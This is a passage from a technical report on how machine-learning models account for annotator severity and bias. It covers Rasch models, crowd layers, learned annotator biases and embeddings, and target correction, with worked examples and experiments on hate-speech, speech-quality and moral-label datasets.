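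Training adjusts the biases together with the other weights, starting from some initial value rather than an advance estimate. If an annotator says "neither" more often than the network predicts, the errors raise that annotator's bias for "neither".

The table has 69 numbers for each theme, of which only 44 can make an independent difference to the predictions. Raising all three of one annotator's biases equally has no effect, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. That leaves two numbers per annotator, or 46. Adding the same row to everyone's biases and subtracting it from *c* also has no effect, which removes two more. This is the zero-point problem from the Rasch model again. Ren and colleagues deal with it by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

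0.05 × ‖ ( *B*₁ + … + *B*₂₃ ) / 23 ‖²

The double bars stand for the length of the average row, so the penalty is smallest when the biases average zero for every label. Each annotator counts equally in this average, although a few labelled most of the tweets.

If there are only two labels, "yes" and "no", only the difference between an annotator's two biases matters. The annotator's severity is the bias for "no" minus the bias for "yes". The table extends this to labels with no natural order, such as virtue, vice and neither.

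To predict what a particular annotator would say, the network must be given that annotator's row. To get one label for a new tweet, Ren and colleagues ran the network with each of the 23 rows, averaged the probabilities and took the most probable label.

This design comes from the crowd layer that Rodrigues and Pereira (2018), in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, added to the end of an ordinary network. The network produces one output per item, and the crowd layer converts that output into a prediction for each annotator. After training, the crowd layer can be removed and the network's own output used as the predicted label, so new items need no information about annotators.

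For numerical ratings, the simplest crowd layer adds one number *b* per annotator to the shared output μ. In a set of film reviews that 137 annotators had rated from 1 to 10, this means 137 extra parameters. If an annotator tends to give 2 points too many, *b* can settle near 2. When that annotator gives a 7 and the shared output is 5, the prediction is exactly right and the network has nothing to correct. The squared error can be written in two ways:

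( μ + *b* − *y* )² = ( μ − ( *y* − *b* ) )²

Adding a bias to the output is therefore the same as subtracting it from the label *y*. On a numerical scale with this loss, a learned bias is a target correction that the network learns during training.

For categories, Rodrigues and Pereira placed the crowd layer after the softmax, so that it acts on probabilities, and then applied softmax again. Without a bias or some rescaling, this limits how confidently the network can predict any annotator's label. The shared probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the second softmax could give a label a probability of at most 73% with two categories, or 28% with the eight categories of one of their image datasets. Ren and colleagues avoid this limit by adding the biases to the logits, before the only softmax.

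### Scales, matrices and vectors

A single bias cannot describe an annotator who uses only the middle of the scale. Rodrigues and Pereira also tried multiplying the shared output by a number *s* for each annotator, with or without a bias. With *s* = 0.5 and *b* = 2.75, outputs of 1 and 10 become 3.25 and 7.75, while 5.5 does not change. Using both *s* and *b* requires two parameters per annotator.

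For categories, each annotator can have a full matrix of weights, which lets the shared probability of one category raise the prediction of another. This helps when, for example, someone often labels open country as coast. Eight categories need 64 weights per annotator. The matrix works much like a confusion matrix, though its entries do not have to be probabilities. Rodrigues and Pereira start every matrix as the identity, which passes the shared output through unchanged, so the output initially means the same thing for every annotator. They found that even adding a bias term to the matrix caused problems. With too many parameters per annotator, the crowd layer can compensate for almost any shared output, which may then stop being a usable label.

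They also describe a version with true confusion matrices, which combines a network with Dawid and Skene's method. The network's prediction for the item takes the place of the category's overall frequency. In Passonneau and Carpenter's example, category 1 had a frequency of 20% and ended up with a probability of 0.11. If a network had read the item and given category 1 a probability of 60%, the calculation would be

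- category 1: 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.029
- category 2: 0.4 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.038

and the result 0.43. The network then trains on these probabilities, the program re-estimates the matrices from them, and the cycle repeats. Rodrigues and Pereira found that one update of the matrices per pass through the data usually worked well, but the best schedule varied between datasets.

All these descriptions act on the network's output, so for a given annotator they adjust two items with the same output in the same way, whatever the items are about. Ren and colleagues also built a version without this restriction. It reduces the tweet to 256 features and gives each annotator a separate final layer, with 256 weights and one constant for each of the three labels. This takes 771 parameters per annotator and 17,733 for all 23 annotators, compared with 69 for the biases. An annotator like Dev,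 who doesn't flag abuse of immigrants but flags mild remarks about Muslims, could have his own weights for the relevant features.

Such a layer needs many labels from each person. The 23 annotators averaged about 5,000 tweets each. In the Berkeley release, the same design would have about 6.1 million annotator parameters and only 135,556 rows to learn them from.

An embedding, a learned vector for each annotator, spreads the cost differently. The network learns from everyone's labels how to use the vectors, and each annotator contributes only the numbers in their own vector. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, add the vector to the text's representation before BERT or a similar model processes it:

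new vector = *t* + *w* *e*ⱼ

The vector *t* belongs to a marker at the start of the text, and the model classifies the text using the processed version of this vector. The annotator's vector *e*ⱼ has the same length as *t*. The network computes the weight *w*, a single number, from both the text and *e*ⱼ, so an annotator's vector can have a large effect on one text and almost none on another.

The smaller version of BERT uses vectors of 768 numbers, so for a set of jokes with 1,059 annotators, the annotator vectors contain about 813,000 parameters. The two matrices for computing *w* add another 1.2 million. Deng and colleagues put the increase in model size at under 1%. That figure fits the larger version of BERT, but for the smaller one the increase is nearly 2%.

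They also tried a description based on the annotator's past labels. Each possible label has a learned vector, and an annotator's description is the average of the vectors for the labels they gave to other texts. Someone who answered "yes" 30% of the time gets 0.3 times the "yes" vector plus 0.7 times the "no" vector. This description contains only the annotator's label frequencies, so it too mixes severity with the content of the batch. But it is easy to compute for a new annotator who has already labelled some texts.

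During training, the average leaves out the label being predicted, but it still carries some information about that label. Suppose an annotator gave three "yes" labels out of ten. The other nine include two "yes" labels if the current label is "yes", and three otherwise. A network that is also given the annotator's identity could learn to use this difference, which would improve its predictions in training but not on new texts. The difference is larger for annotators who gave fewer labels.

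Xu and Jurgens describe a newer design that uses a second network to generate a small set of adjustments to the language model's weights for each annotator, instead of storing a vector for each one. This makes the method easier to extend to large crowds.

### Average and bias in speech ratings

Developers of synthetic speech ask people to rate how good each sample sounds and call the average rating the mean opinion score. Networks built to estimate this score have to predict the average accurately, not just imitate individual annotators.

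Leng, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *MBNet*, used two networks side by side. One receives the sample *x* and predicts its average rating, *f*(*x*). The other receives the sample and the annotator's identity, and predicts how far that annotator's rating will be from the average, *g*(*x*, *j*). Training minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

( *f*(*x*) − average rating )² + 4 ( *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*, *j*) − rating by *j* )²

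In *LDNet*, Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2021) chose the weights of 1 and 4 for their own version, which had 1.38 million parameters in total. For a new sample, the prediction is *f*(*x*), and the second network isn't needed.

The first error trains *f* on the average rating from the sample's annotators, including any leniency they share. Whether the second error corrects for this depends on *g*. Suppose a sample deserves a 3, but all its annotators are one point too generous and give it a 4. If *g* were a fixed number for each annotator, learned from many samples, it would be 1 for all of them. The second error would then pull *f* towards 3, and the best compromise would be 3.2. But *g* also receives the sample, so it can output 0 for this one. Then *f* = 4 makes both errors zero, and the predicted average still includes the leniency.

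Huang and colleagues make a different criticism of the design, that it is wasteful for two networks to analyse the sample separately when annotators share many standards for judging speech, particularly if one network has no role in the final prediction. Their network, LDNet, trains only on individual ratings. It has one large part that extracts features from the sample and a small part that combines those features with the annotator's identity. They argue that if annotators differ only by a shift, the small part can be very simple. Replacing a more complex version of it with a plain layer reduced the network from 1.48 million parameters to 0.96 million.

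LDNet has no separate output for the average rating, so Huang and colleagues propose two ways to compute it. One, "all listeners", runs the network once for each annotator in the training data and averages the results. In one of their datasets, 270 people rated 20,580 samples, with four ratings per sample. Each prediction is then the average of 270 simulated ratings, as if everyone had rated every sample.

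The other way takes less computation. It adds an imaginary annotator, the "mean listener", whose rating for each training sample is the average of the real ones, so a sample with four ratings now has five. For a new sample, the network predicts the mean listener's rating in a single run. Each average in the training data still reflects how lenient its annotators were, but if samples were assigned to annotators at random, these errors should partly cancel out over many similar samples.

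### Correcting the labels before training

Kennedy and colleagues also trained a simpler network to predict the hatefulness scores directly. The many-facet Rasch model had already adjusted these scores for severity, so the training data needed only one row per comment, with its text and score. The network turns the text into a vector, passes it through one or more further layers and outputs a single number. Training minimises the squared error. The network has no severity input and no final Rasch step. One version, which kept the language model fixed, had 32,897 trainable parameters, 642 fewer than the corresponding version that predicted the ten answers.

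*Learning Automated Essay Scoring Models Using Item-Response-Theory-Based Scores* (Uto and Okano, 2021) applies target correction to essays. In the first stage, a relative of the Rasch model estimates each essay's quality θ from the marks. It gives each annotator a severity, a slope for consistency and separate step difficulties, which makes five free parameters on a five-point scale. In the second stage, a network learns to predict θ from the text. The network's output lies between 0 and 1, so the method rescales θ from the range −3 to 3 and moves the few values outside that range to the nearest end. An essay with θ = 1.5 has a training target of 0.75.

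The network's output for a new essay is converted back to the θ scale. Teachers and students expect an ordinary mark, so the first-stage model then calculates each annotator's expected mark for the essay, and the final mark is the average of these. Because this average depends on the annotators' severity, a harsher panel would lower all the marks, though it would not change the order of the essays.

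With target correction, the Rasch equation can still be used to predict an individual annotator's label from the network's estimate of the comment's position and the annotator's severity, if that severity is known.

### Estimating first or learning jointly

Severity inputs and target correction both depend on estimates made before training, while the crowd layer, the bias table and the annotator vectors learn from the text and the labels together. The choice affects how easily a new annotator can join:

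| Design | Numbers describing each annotator | What a new annotator requires |
|---|---|---|
| Severity input (Kennedy and colleagues) | 1 | A severity estimate from a few labels on comments with known positions |
| Learned biases (Ren and colleagues) | 3 per theme | Fitting 3 numbers, with the rest of the network fixed |
| Separate final layer (Ren and colleagues) | 771 per theme | Fitting 771 numbers |
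| Annotator vector (Deng and colleagues) | 768 in the smaller BERT | Fitting 768 numbers |
| Average of past labels (Deng and colleagues) | None of their own | Some past labels |
| Target correction (Uto and Okano) | None in the network | Nothing, unless the aim is to predict that person's labels |

Adding a learned bias for a new annotator after training is not much harder than estimating a severity. The network stays fixed, its prediction from the text replaces the comment's position, and the rest of the calculation is the same. A severity input has the practical advantage that the network has already learned how to use any value, so it needs no further fitting. The larger descriptions are harder to add, because twenty labels from a new annotator provide very little evidence about 771 numbers.

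Estimating severity first also means that the network uses an uncertain estimate as if it were exact. In a linear model, random error in an input shrinks its learned weight to the true weight multiplied by the input's reliability. At the Berkeley reliability of 0.94 the loss is slight, but at 0.5 the learned effect of severity would be half its true size. Using shrunken severities corrects the average effect but not the errors for individual annotators. Target correction has a similar problem with the scores that the network learns to predict. A score based on four contradictory labels counts as much in the squared error as one based on a thousand consistent labels, unless the researcher gives uncertain scores less weight.

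Kennedy and colleagues estimated severities from all the comments before training the network, so an annotator's severity partly reflects their answers to comments in the test data. This is a risk when testing such a network, though the effect is probably small with up to 26 comments per annotator. Miłkowski and colleagues avoided the risk by calculating each annotator's bias from texts that they used for nothing else.

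Joint training uses the text as evidence, which the Rasch model does not. If a comment has only one label, the Rasch model can't distinguish a mild comment from a severe annotator. A network may have been trained on hundreds of similar comments labelled by other people, which provide a basis for estimating the annotator's severity. In principle, this allows comparisons between groups of annotators who have no items in common. In *自動採点技術と項目反応理論に基づくテスト等化を通じた論述式回答評価の高精度化*, a paper in Japanese on essay tests, Aramaki and Uto propose using an automated essay scorer to make such comparisons when separate groups of annotators mark separate groups of candidates.

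This works only if the groups receive similar material. Ren and colleagues' tweets cover seven topics, and their map of which annotators share tweets splits into clusters, although it omits pairs of annotators with fewer than 500 tweets in common. If one lenient cluster had labelled all the tweets on a topic, the network could recognise the topic from the words and predict more moral labels for it, so the cluster's leniency would become part of the learned label. A Rasch model could not solve this either, but the missing link between the groups would be easier to notice.

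When Ren and colleagues replaced the biases learned in joint training with ratios of label frequencies, the predictions were about equally good, even though the two sets of biases differed considerably in size. They had around 5,000 tweets per annotator, so their label frequencies were much less noisy than they would be in the Berkeley data.

#### Should the bias depend on the text?

People's standards do vary with the subject, so a bias that can change with the text is more realistic than a constant shift. But it makes the division between item and annotator harder to pin down. Suppose a network predicts a label as *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*, *j*), where *f* describes the item and *g* the annotator. For any function *k* of the text,

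*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*, *j*) = [ *f*(*x*) + *k*(*x*) ] + [ *g*(*x*, *j*) − *k*(*x*) ].

It is impossible to tell from the labels which version is right. If *g* depends only on the annotator, *k* must be a constant, and setting the average bias to zero is enough to determine it. If *g* may depend on the text, the annotators' biases must average to zero for each text. Averaging the predictions of all annotators, as LDNet can do, achieves this.

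But the average is only as good as the individual predictions. Most annotators never labelled anything like a given item, and a flexible description of an annotator can be badly wrong outside the material that the annotator saw. Ren and colleagues blame this for the poor consensus labels they got from their version with 771 parameters per annotator. A constant bias is safer for unfamiliar texts because it assumes that the annotator is equally severe about everything.

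## Theory: how a severity input changes the learned label

A network that receives only text learns to predict the average label from the annotators who labeled similar texts. Adding a severity input makes it learn to predict the label an annotator of a given severity would give, so someone has to choose a severity before it can label a new item.

### What a text-only network learns

Suppose that a share *q* of the labels for a certain kind of comment are "yes", and the network gives "yes" a probability of *p*. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, then averages

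−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

per label. This is smallest when *p* = *q*, so the network does best by predicting the share of "yes" labels. Squared error leads to the same result. If annotators follow the Rasch model, the share is

*q*(*x*) = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ(*x*) × logistic( θ(*x*) − αⱼ ),

where logistic(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*) turns log-odds into a probability. Here θ(*x*) is the position of comment *x* relative to the difficulty of the question, αⱼ is the severity of annotator *j*, and *w*ⱼ(*x*) is the fraction of labels on such comments that came from annotator *j*. These fractions depend on how the project distributed its work, but they affect the learned label all the same.

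Suppose a comment is at 1 logit, and half the annotators in the pool are lenient (severity −2) and half are severe (severity 2). A lenient annotator says "yes" with probability logistic(3) = 0.95, and a severe one with probability logistic(−1) = 0.27.

| Who labelled such comments | Text-only network | Severity input, set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds in equal number | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Only lenient annotators | 0.95 | 0.73 |
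| Only severe annotators | 0.27 | 0.73 |

In the right-hand column, the network has learned the best prediction, logistic( θ(*x*) − α ), for each combination of text and severity. The fractions *w*ⱼ(*x*) determine how often each combination occurs in the training data, but don't change the best prediction for it. The last two rows also assume that the network learned the effect of severity from other comments that both kinds of annotator labelled.

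The two networks give different results even with equal numbers of lenient and severe annotators. The logistic curve flattens towards 1, so the probability is only 0.22 higher for the lenient annotators than the average annotator's 0.73, but 0.46 lower for the severe ones. Averaging the two groups' answers gives 0.61, which corresponds to a logit of 0.45. A text-only network therefore places this comment less than half as far from the borderline as it is.

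### Choosing a severity for new items

The natural severity to use for a new comment is zero, the average of the pool. In slides from November 2020, Kennedy and colleagues say it would be "set to 0 presumably". The output then estimates how an annotator of average severity would answer, even if the pool contains no such annotator. In the example above, every annotator is at −2 or 2, so the 0.73 comes from the shape of the logistic curve. A network with nonlinear layers could interpolate differently between those two severities. This is less of a worry in the Berkeley data, where, according to the slides, severities are centred on zero and lie between −3 and 3.

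Another option is to run the network once for each annotator in the pool and average the predictions, as in the "all listeners" method for speech ratings. For the comment at 1 logit this gives 0.61, regardless of who labelled similar comments in training. The average estimates the share of the pool that would flag the comment, so it is the right quantity for predicting how many people would object to it. It depends on who is in the pool, so adding more extreme annotators on both sides would move the prediction for this comment closer to 0.5.

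Sachdeva and colleagues point out that the user can also set the severity deliberately, so that one trained network produces lenient or strict scores. A children's site that wants to remove more comments would choose a negative severity, since a lenient annotator on a hatefulness scale flags more. The table compares the options for the same pool:

| Position of the comment | Severity 0 | Average over the pool | Severity −1 | Severity 1 |
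|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

If the site flags everything above 0.5, the first two options give the same decisions here because the pool is symmetrical, but they can differ in a lopsided pool. Suppose nine annotators in ten have a severity of −0.5 and the tenth has a severity of 4.5, so the average severity is still zero. For a comment at −0.2, setting the severity to zero gives 0.45, while averaging over the annotators gives 0.52. The results differ because most of this pool would flag the comment, but one very severe annotator in ten pulls up the average severity.

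Some designs leave the choice of reference annotator implicit. When the crowd layer of Rodrigues and Pereira only adds a bias to a numerical rating, removing the layer after training amounts to choosing an annotator with a bias of zero. The meaning of zero depends on the starting values and on any constraint or penalty used in training. Target correction fixes the reference annotator earlier, when the researcher chooses the zero point of the Rasch scale.

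### The threshold moves and the ranking stays

In every column of the table, the probability rises with the comment's position. This must happen if severity is purely additive, because subtracting the same number from two positions preserves their order. Averaging over the pool also preserves the order, since each annotator's probability rises with the position.

Changing the severity *s* at prediction time therefore does the same job as changing the threshold for flagging. If a site flags comments with a probability above *t*, it flags those for which

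θ > *s* + ln( *t* / (1 − *t*) ).

A severity of 1 with a threshold of 0.5 flags the same comments as a severity of 0 with a threshold of 0.73, so a site that can already adjust its threshold gains nothing by also adjusting the severity. Any performance measure that depends only on how the comments are ranked is also the same at every severity setting.

The severity input can still improve the ranking by changing what the network learns in training. Suppose one comment is at 1 logit and another is at −1, and that only severe annotators labelled comments like the first and only lenient annotators labelled comments like the second. A text-only network gives the first, more hateful comment 0.27 and the second 0.73. A network that has correctly learned the effect of severity ranks the two correctly at any severity the user then chooses.

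If severity affects some comments more than others, the severity setting can also change how the model ranks comments. For example, annotators might differ greatly over insults but little over threats, so suppose each unit of severity lowers an insult's logit by 1 and a threat's by only 0.2. An insult with a logit of 1.5 and a threat with a logit of 1 at severity zero have probabilities of 0.82 and 0.73. At severity 2, the probabilities are 0.38 and 0.65, so the threat ranks higher. A network with nonlinear layers can learn such a pattern. Its user then has to decide which severity level's ranking to use, because changing the threshold doesn't reorder the comments.

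### When the input should help

Random assignment removes most of the problem. If each comment goes to annotators drawn at random, the fractions *w*ⱼ(*x*) are the same for all kinds of comment apart from chance. With unlimited data, the text-only network would then learn the average over the pool, 0.61 in the example, and would rank comments in the same order as the network with a severity input. Averaging the severity-input network's predictions over the pool would also give 0.61.

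With limited data, the severity input can still reduce noise. Suppose labels are numbers on an unlimited scale, and severities and all other noise each have a standard deviation of 1. The average of four labels has a standard error of 0.71, and subtracting known severities lowers it to 0.50. With 100 labels, the figures are 0.14 and 0.10, which is the same proportional improvement but a much smaller absolute one. A network also pools information across similar comments, so its estimate for a comment with only four labels may in effect draw on the labels of dozens of others.

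A severity input helps less with yes-or-no labels, because much of their variation is chance. For the comment at 1 logit, annotator severity accounts for 49% of the variance in the labels if the severities are −2 and 2, and 17% if they are −1 and 1, which is more realistic.

The severity input will also do little if annotators hardly differ in severity or if they disagree for other reasons. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a study of evaluations by AI developers and outside parties, fitted separate effects for annotators and items as a check on its ratings. Items varied more than annotators in five of seven categories. For sensitive content, the standard deviation was 1.50 for items and 0.31 for annotators, and the study concludes that much of the disagreement was specific to items. *Who and What?* (2026) suggests that label variation may come largely from individual differences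 over certain items, more than from annotators' characteristics or the items alone. A single severity value per annotator cannot represent such differences.

A severity input should therefore help most when lenient and severe annotators labeled different material and each item has few labels. But the effect of severity is also hard to estimate from such data.

### When assignment follows content

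Search engines have a similar problem, because people click on the top results partly for their relevance and partly for their position. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, studied networks that add a number for a result's position to a number for its relevance, then turn the sum into a click probability. Mathematically, the position acts like an annotator, apart from the sign, and the result acts like an item. The search engine's ranking determines which results appear in which positions, just as a project manager determines which annotators label which items.

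Earlier researchers had noticed that these networks performed worse when they learned from the clicks of a better search engine. One explanation was that a good engine puts relevant results at the top, so that relevance and position become entangled. Hager and colleagues show that this is harmless under two conditions: the data must be sufficient to separate the two effects, and the model must be capable of matching the true probabilities. In terms of annotators, training settles where

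Σⱼ *w*ⱼ(*x*) × ( true probability − predicted probability ) = 0

for each item, and a similar sum is zero for each annotator. If the model can match every true probability, all the differences are zero and the weights *w*ⱼ(*x*) don't matter. If it can't, training has to balance errors against one another, and the weights determine which errors count most.

Their simulations confirm both cases. They generated a million search sessions with known position effects, using data from the Bing search engine. When the model had the right form, it recovered the position effects even if the engine always showed the same ranking. When they fitted a linear model to nonlinear behaviour, or gave the engine 136 features and the model only 100, the estimates were wrong, and they got worse as the ranking became less random.

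A problem similar to the missing-features case can arise in content moderation. Suppose a company has a specialist team label the comments that users report, and the network receives the text but not the fact that it was reported. If reported comments are one logit more hateful than their text suggests, perhaps because of an attached picture, a network that learns annotators' biases jointly with the text will attribute the extra flags to the specialists and estimate them to be one logit too lenient. A Rasch model can avoid this error if the specialists and the ordinary annotators label some of the same reported comments, because it estimates a separate position for each comment instead of predicting it from the text.

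Where the model cannot be corrected, Hager and colleagues suggest weighting each observation by one divided by the probability of its combination of inputs. For annotators, this means a label counts for more if people of that kind rarely receive such items. In the simulations, the weights reduced the influence of the ranking when it was partly random. They had no effect when the ranking was deterministic, because no weight can make up for combinations that never occur. The errors caused by using the wrong model also remained.

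### When the text reveals the annotator

Suppose the lenient annotators label all the comments about football and the severe ones all the comments about politics. The network can recognise the topic, so it can fit the labels equally well with a four-logit difference between the annotators, between the topics, or any mixture of the two.

The solution training reaches depends on the starting values and on the penalties for large weights. The network might, for example, attribute half of each annotator's severity to the topic. With the severity input set to zero, a football comment at 1 logit would then get logistic(2) = 0.88 and an equally hateful political comment would get logistic(0) = 0.50, when both should get 0.73. This gap is smaller than the text-only network's, which gave 0.95 and 0.27, but the annotators' severity still affects the learned label.

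Similar texts can sometimes link groups that share no items. Hager and colleagues prove that the unknown shifts of two groups can differ by at most

2 × *L* × (distance between a text from one group and a text from the other),

where *L* is the steepest rate at which the network's output can change as the text's features change. If the football and political comments include some nearly identical insults, the distance is small and the two shifts must be nearly equal. But large language models can respond very differently to small changes in a text, so *L* may be large and the guarantee weak. Hager and colleagues recommend fewer features, shallower networks or stronger penalties when randomised data are not available. They acknowledge that this may conflict with the need for a model flexible enough to match people's behaviour.

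Estimating severity beforehand from shared reference comments gives the network correct severities, but with the football and politics data, the network could still ignore them and rely on the topic. A researcher can prevent this by subtracting the estimated severity from the network's logit, with a fixed weight of 1, or by using target correction. With either method, the network learns only what remains. If the project is still collecting labels, it is simpler to assign a random part of each topic's comments to the other group of annotators, which also shows whether severity is the same for both topics.

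### Errors in the severity estimate

A severity estimated from few labels corrects too little, because the network learns a smaller effect for a less reliable estimate. If severities have a standard deviation of 1 and each annotator has given four yes-or-no labels on borderline comments, the reliability is about 0.5. If only annotators who are lenient by two logits labelled the comments at 1 logit, the network attributes one logit of that leniency to severity and the other to the comments. The learned label at severity zero is then 0.88. The uncorrected label is 0.95 and the right answer is 0.73, so the correction closes only about a third of the gap. At the Berkeley reliability of 0.94, the label would be 0.75.

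Shrinking the estimates towards the average of the whole pool does not solve this problem, because it makes a lenient team look closer to average than it is. Shrinking each annotator's estimate towards their own team's average would be better, provided that shared items show how the teams compare.

Leakage has the opposite effect. If the severity estimate includes the label that the network is supposed to predict, severity seems more informative than it is. For example, annotators who label four comments each by tossing a coin have no real severity. But a model given each annotator's share of "yes" labels can predict their more frequent answer, and it will be right for 69% of those labels on average. It would be right for only half of new labels. With 26 labels per annotator, it would still be right for 58% of the labels used in the estimate.

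If an annotator's severity is calculated from the same labels the network is trained to predict, the network relies too heavily on the severity input. If severities are also calculated from test labels, as they were in the Berkeley project, the test overstates how well the network predicts individual labels. Keeping all the reviews of a comment on one side of the split does not prevent this, since each annotator's reviews can fall on both sides. One remedy for the problem in training is to divide each annotator's training labels into five parts and calculate the severity for each part from the other four. Severities for the test should come only from training labels.

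### Which parts of a label the input removes

The fuller version of Chew and colleagues' framework divides a label into five components. Severity belongs to only one, the annotator's stable tendency.

| Component | Text-only network | With a severity input |
|---|---|---|
| The item's shared meaning | Learned | Learned |
| Difficulty of the item for everyone | Learned as if it belonged to the item's meaning | The same |
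| The annotator's own interpretation of this item | Averaged over whoever labelled similar items | Mostly the same |
| The annotator's stable tendency | Averaged over whoever labelled similar items | The severity part is separated, relative to the pool |
| Momentary noise | Averages out with enough labels | The same |

They tested the framework on 500 pairs of sentences, for which four annotators had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed the pooled labels and explanations without being told who had written them. On average, a reviewer accepted about 90% of them. The reviewers' strictness had a standard deviation of 1.08 logits, so a reviewer one standard deviation stricter than average would accept 76%, and one who was more lenient by the same amount would accept 97%. This strictness is what this report means by severity,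 though four people are too few to measure its spread well. Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's labels more or less often than their general strictness predicted, with a standard deviation of 0.48, and a severity input would not remove this variation.

In the same data, how much annotators vary depends on what counts as the truth. When Chew and colleagues defined an error as a departure from the consensus, the standard deviation was 0.74 for item effects and 0.30 for annotator effects. When they defined it as a label that the annotator later rejected, the figures were 0.05 and 1.19. These effects concern the chance of an error, not severity itself, but the choice of a reference annotator also depends on what counts as the truth. Setting severity to zero makes sense if annotators are all trying to measure one thing and differ in their thresholds. If they hold different but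 stable views of what the label means, setting it to zero produces a compromise that perhaps none of them would accept.

Chew and colleagues warn that the components become hard to separate when there are few annotators, few repeated labels or little overlap. Most crowd-labelled datasets have no repeated labels, so an annotator's own interpretation of an item cannot be distinguished from a momentary slip.

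### Why "debiased" means relative to the pool

In their slides, Kennedy and colleagues describe their scores as "debiased" from how people labelled the data. In theory, the method can remove the effect of which annotators in the pool happened to label a comment, but not the bias of the pool as a whole. For the Berkeley dataset, the pool was Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who took part in August and September 2019 and passed the researchers' quality checks.

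A comment's score depends on which annotators are in the pool. Suppose a researcher removes half of the lenient annotators from the example with severities of −2 and 2. The average severity rises to 0.67, and resetting the average to zero lowers every comment's position by 0.67. The comment at 1 logit moves to 0.33, and its probability at severity zero drops from 0.73 to 0.58, although the comment and people's opinions of it are the same. The ranking doesn't change, but a site that kept its threshold at 0.6 would stop flagging the comment.

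A bias that all annotators share can also depend on the text. Write it as *b*(*x*). The labels then follow

logistic( θ(*x*) + *b*(*x*) − αⱼ ),

and the network can learn only the sum θ(*x*) + *b*(*x*). If everyone takes sarcastic praise literally, *b*(*x*) is negative for sarcastic comments, and the network learns that sarcasm is harmless. Unlike a constant shift, this changes the ranking. Collecting more labels from the same pool would only make the wrong answer more precise.

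Models that estimate annotators' ability instead of their severity have a related weakness. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely annotators were to be right without using the true labels. For yes-or-no questions, such a model fits the data equally well if every inferred answer is reversed and good annotators are treated as bad ones. The researchers choose between these two solutions by starting from the majority vote. This is usually sensible, and on most of their six datasets the estimates correlated highly with those from models given the true labels. But if most annotators misread sarcasm, the few who understand it will tend to get low ability estimates.

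Statistical corrections that combine several labels per item also need an assumption about the errors annotators share. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations* (Nakamura, 2025) presents a method that requires annotators' errors to depend on neither the true label nor the content of the text. A habit of misreading sarcasm violates this condition, and so does ordinary severity on a logit scale, because it causes more errors on borderline comments than on blatant ones. Nakamura proposes testing the condition with a small number of the researchers' own labels.

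Outside labels can also correct a constant shift. Suppose the crowd is one logit more lenient than a court. A comment that a judge would flag half the time then lies at 1 on the crowd's scale, and at severity zero the network gives it a 0.73 probability of being flagged. If the judge labels some comments from the corpus, the Rasch model can treat the judge as another annotator and estimate a severity of about 1. With that severity as input, the network gives the comment a probability of 0.50. Labels on a hundred borderline comments would give the severity estimate a standard error of about 0.2 logits. But if the judge and the crowd disagree only about certain kinds of comment, such as sarcasm, no single severity will reproduce the judge's decisions. The network would then need the judge's labels on those comments in its training data.

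## Experiments on predicting each annotator's own labels

Most experiments with annotator information test how well a network predicts individual labels. Researchers hide some of the labels in a dataset, train one network on the text alone and another on the text plus a description of the annotator, and compare how well the two predict the hidden labels.

### New texts or new annotators

The result depends on which labels the researchers hold out for testing. If they split the data by text, they hold out every label on the test texts, but the network has trained on the same annotators' labels for other texts. If they split it by annotator, they hold out every label from certain annotators, so the network has no evidence of those annotators' severity. They can also hold out some of each annotator's labels regardless of text. The network may then have trained on other annotators' labels for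 the same text, which makes the task easier.

Accuracy, the share of hidden labels that a network predicts correctly, is misleading when one label dominates. In the moral tweets used by Ren and colleagues, 91% of the labels for the theme of purity are "neither", so a network that always predicts "neither" is right 91% of the time. Many researchers therefore report macro F1. A label's F1 score combines the share of predictions of that label that are correct with the share of its true cases that the network finds. Macro F1 averages these scores with equal weight, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Always predicting "neither" gives F1 scores of 95, 0 and 0 for the three labels, and a macro F1 of only 32 out of 100.

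### Moral labels from 23 annotators

Ren and colleagues divided their 35,108 tweets into five parts, keeping all the labels on a tweet together. They tested on each part in turn after training on the other four, so the tweets were new and the 23 annotators familiar. They compared a network that received only the text with one that added a learned bias for each annotator and one that gave each annotator a separate linear layer. The training was otherwise as similar as possible. The table gives the text-only network's macro F1 for individual labels and the number of points that each description of the annotator added:

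| Theme | Text only | Gain from biases | Gain from linear layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | 6.4 | 16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| Overall, as published | 62.6 | 4.2 | 10.2 |

(The five gains from the biases actually average 4.0.) The biases raise the overall score to 66.8 with 69 parameters per theme, while the linear layers raise it to 72.8 with 17,733. A constant shift for each annotator therefore gives about two fifths of the gain from the much richer description.

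Nearly all of the improvement is in the rare labels. For tweets that annotators marked as expressing purity, F1 rose from 33.5 to 43.2 with the biases and to 60.0 with the linear layers. For the "neither" label on the same theme, it rose only from 95.5 to 96.8 even with the linear layers. Macro F1 gives these rare labels two thirds of the weight, so the gain in accuracy would be smaller.

Ren and colleagues point out that the linear layers helped most on authority, loyalty and purity, where the annotators agreed least. The gains from the biases alone fit this pattern less well. They were 7.3 points on authority but only 2.2 on loyalty, less than the 2.8 on care. Annotator information can help more when agreement is low, but a bias is a constant shift, so it captures only disagreement that comes from how readily each annotator uses a label.

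The learned biases also suggest that one severity per person would be too simple for these data. Four annotators had labelled similar tweets, which makes them easier to compare. Two leaned towards "neither" on both care and fairness, as generally severe annotators would. The other two had similar biases on care, both preferring the vice label to the virtue label, but on fairness one leaned towards "neither" and the other away from it.

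#### Raw label frequencies

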